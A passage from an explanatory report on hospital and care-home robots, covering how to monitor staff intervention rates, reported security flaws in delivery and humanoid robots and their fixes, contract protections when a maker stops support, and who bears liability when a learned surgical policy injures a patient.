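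The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the usual intervention rate. Ten interventions in 200 tasks are compatible with a true rate from 2.4% to 9%, so the hospital should measure the usual rate over at least 1,000 tasks. Interventions also come in clusters, since one broken lift can cause ten in an afternoon. Recording the place, cause and software version of each intervention would help staff tell a broken lift from a bad update.

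A falling rescue rate doesn't always mean the robot is improving, because staff may have stopped sending it on difficult errands or stopped recording rescues. The hospital should therefore also track the number and type of tasks. After a serious injury, or a near miss that could have caused one, it should act without waiting for the end of the monitoring period.

### Security flaws

Someone who breaks into a robot on a hospital network can also change how it behaves. In 2022, Aethon fixed five flaws in the system that controls its TUG delivery robots. CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs* reports that Cynerio, a security company, found the flaws during an audit at a hospital. Attackers could have cancelled deliveries, opened drawers, interfered with lifts, and seen maps of the hospital and images from the robots' cameras. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base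 Server*, a US government advisory, rates the worst flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Aethon updated the software and checked the firewalls at every site. Neither Aethon nor Cynerio found evidence that anyone had used the flaws in an attack.

Other makers have responded more slowly. Pudu makes service robots, some of which deliver medicines in hospitals. In 2025, a researcher found that attackers could send Pudu's service robots anywhere and make them carry out commands, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker's home* (2025). BobDaHacker's *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* says the company ignored emails for weeks, then fixed everything within two days of replying, after its customers had been alerted.

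Humanoid robots have had similar security flaws. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw that gave attackers complete control of several Unitree humanoids and robot dogs, in an attack that could spread from one robot to another. The researchers published the flaw after Unitree stopped answering them, and Unitree then said it had completed most of the fixes. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that another researcher disclosed two more flaws in August 2026. These exposed the computer that controls the G1 EDU humanoid's movement, cameras and speakers. Unitree had already fixed its online service in July. In September, it released new robot software that reportedly blocks the attack, though the researcher has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and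 AI codebreakers* (2026).

The main risk from companion robots may be to privacy. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that a researcher could access 13 million conversations. People with dementia might tell a robot things they would not knowingly share with strangers.

Many known robot flaws may remain unfixed. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a public database, launched in December 2026, in which 127 of 255 flaws had a confirmed fix. Before buying, a hospital should ask who will fix flaws and how quickly. CISA recommends keeping such systems off the public internet and separate from the business network. An emergency stop should work without the network so that staff can stop a robot that an attacker controls.

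### When the maker is sold or stops support

A sale can leave customers and patients unsure whom to ask about a problem. Acclarent, the company behind the TruDi's AI features, belonged to Johnson & Johnson until Integra bought it in 2024. When Reuters asked about the injury reports, Johnson & Johnson referred the questions to Integra. Acclarent says in court filings that it distributed the device but didn't design or manufacture it.

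If a manufacturer goes out of business or discontinues a robot, a robot that depends on the manufacturer's server may stop working as soon as the server is shut down. One that runs its own software can keep working, but it will get no more security fixes, and spare parts will eventually run out. The hospital may also lose access to the only people who can explain why a learned policy made a particular movement, and care home residents may lose a companion.

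A hospital has the most influence before it signs the contract. The contract could require several months' notice, a minimum period of repairs and security updates, and a version that works without the maker's server. It could also give the hospital copies of its maps and activity logs, and require any new owner of the company to accept the same terms. These promises are worth less if the company goes bankrupt. Leasing reduces the money at risk but doesn't keep the robot running, so the hospital should still be able to do the job the old way.

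### Who is responsible for an injury

Each party is usually responsible for the part of the work it controls. Clinicians answer for careless treatment, hospitals for training, maintenance and their employees' mistakes, and manufacturers for defective products and inadequate warnings. The details vary between countries, and several parties can share the blame.

| What went wrong | Who would probably have to answer |
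|---|---|
| A surgeon used the robot without proper training | The surgeon, and the hospital that allowed it |
| The hospital ignored a repair notice | The hospital |
| An instrument broke because of a manufacturing fault | The maker |
| A learned policy cut the wrong duct while a surgeon supervised | Unclear |

The last case is difficult partly because a supervising surgeon may not have time to intervene. The motorised endoscope tested in Hong Kong typically lunged within 0.15 seconds, too fast for most people to react. It seems unfair to blame a surgeon for failing to stop such a movement, but more reasonable if the surgeon had ten seconds to notice that the robot was approaching the wrong duct.

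It is also unclear when a learned policy counts as defective. If a robot injures fewer patients than surgeons do but sometimes makes an error no surgeon would make, an injured patient could argue that better training data would have prevented the error, while the maker could reply that the robot was safer overall. If the hospital had supplied recordings for retraining or changed the settings, the maker might try to shift some of the blame to the hospital.

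The two stroke patients' lawsuits over the TruDi were still pending when Reuters reported on them in February 2026. Even a ruling might settle few legal questions about robots, because the surgeon moved the instruments and the software only showed where they were. No court seems to have ruled yet on an injury caused by a surgical policy that chose its own movements.

An injured patient would need evidence of what the robot did. The hospital should keep the camera images, commands, software version and record of interventions for each operation, under the same privacy rules as other medical records. If only the maker has these logs, the patient and the hospital would have to get them from a company with a strong interest in the outcome.
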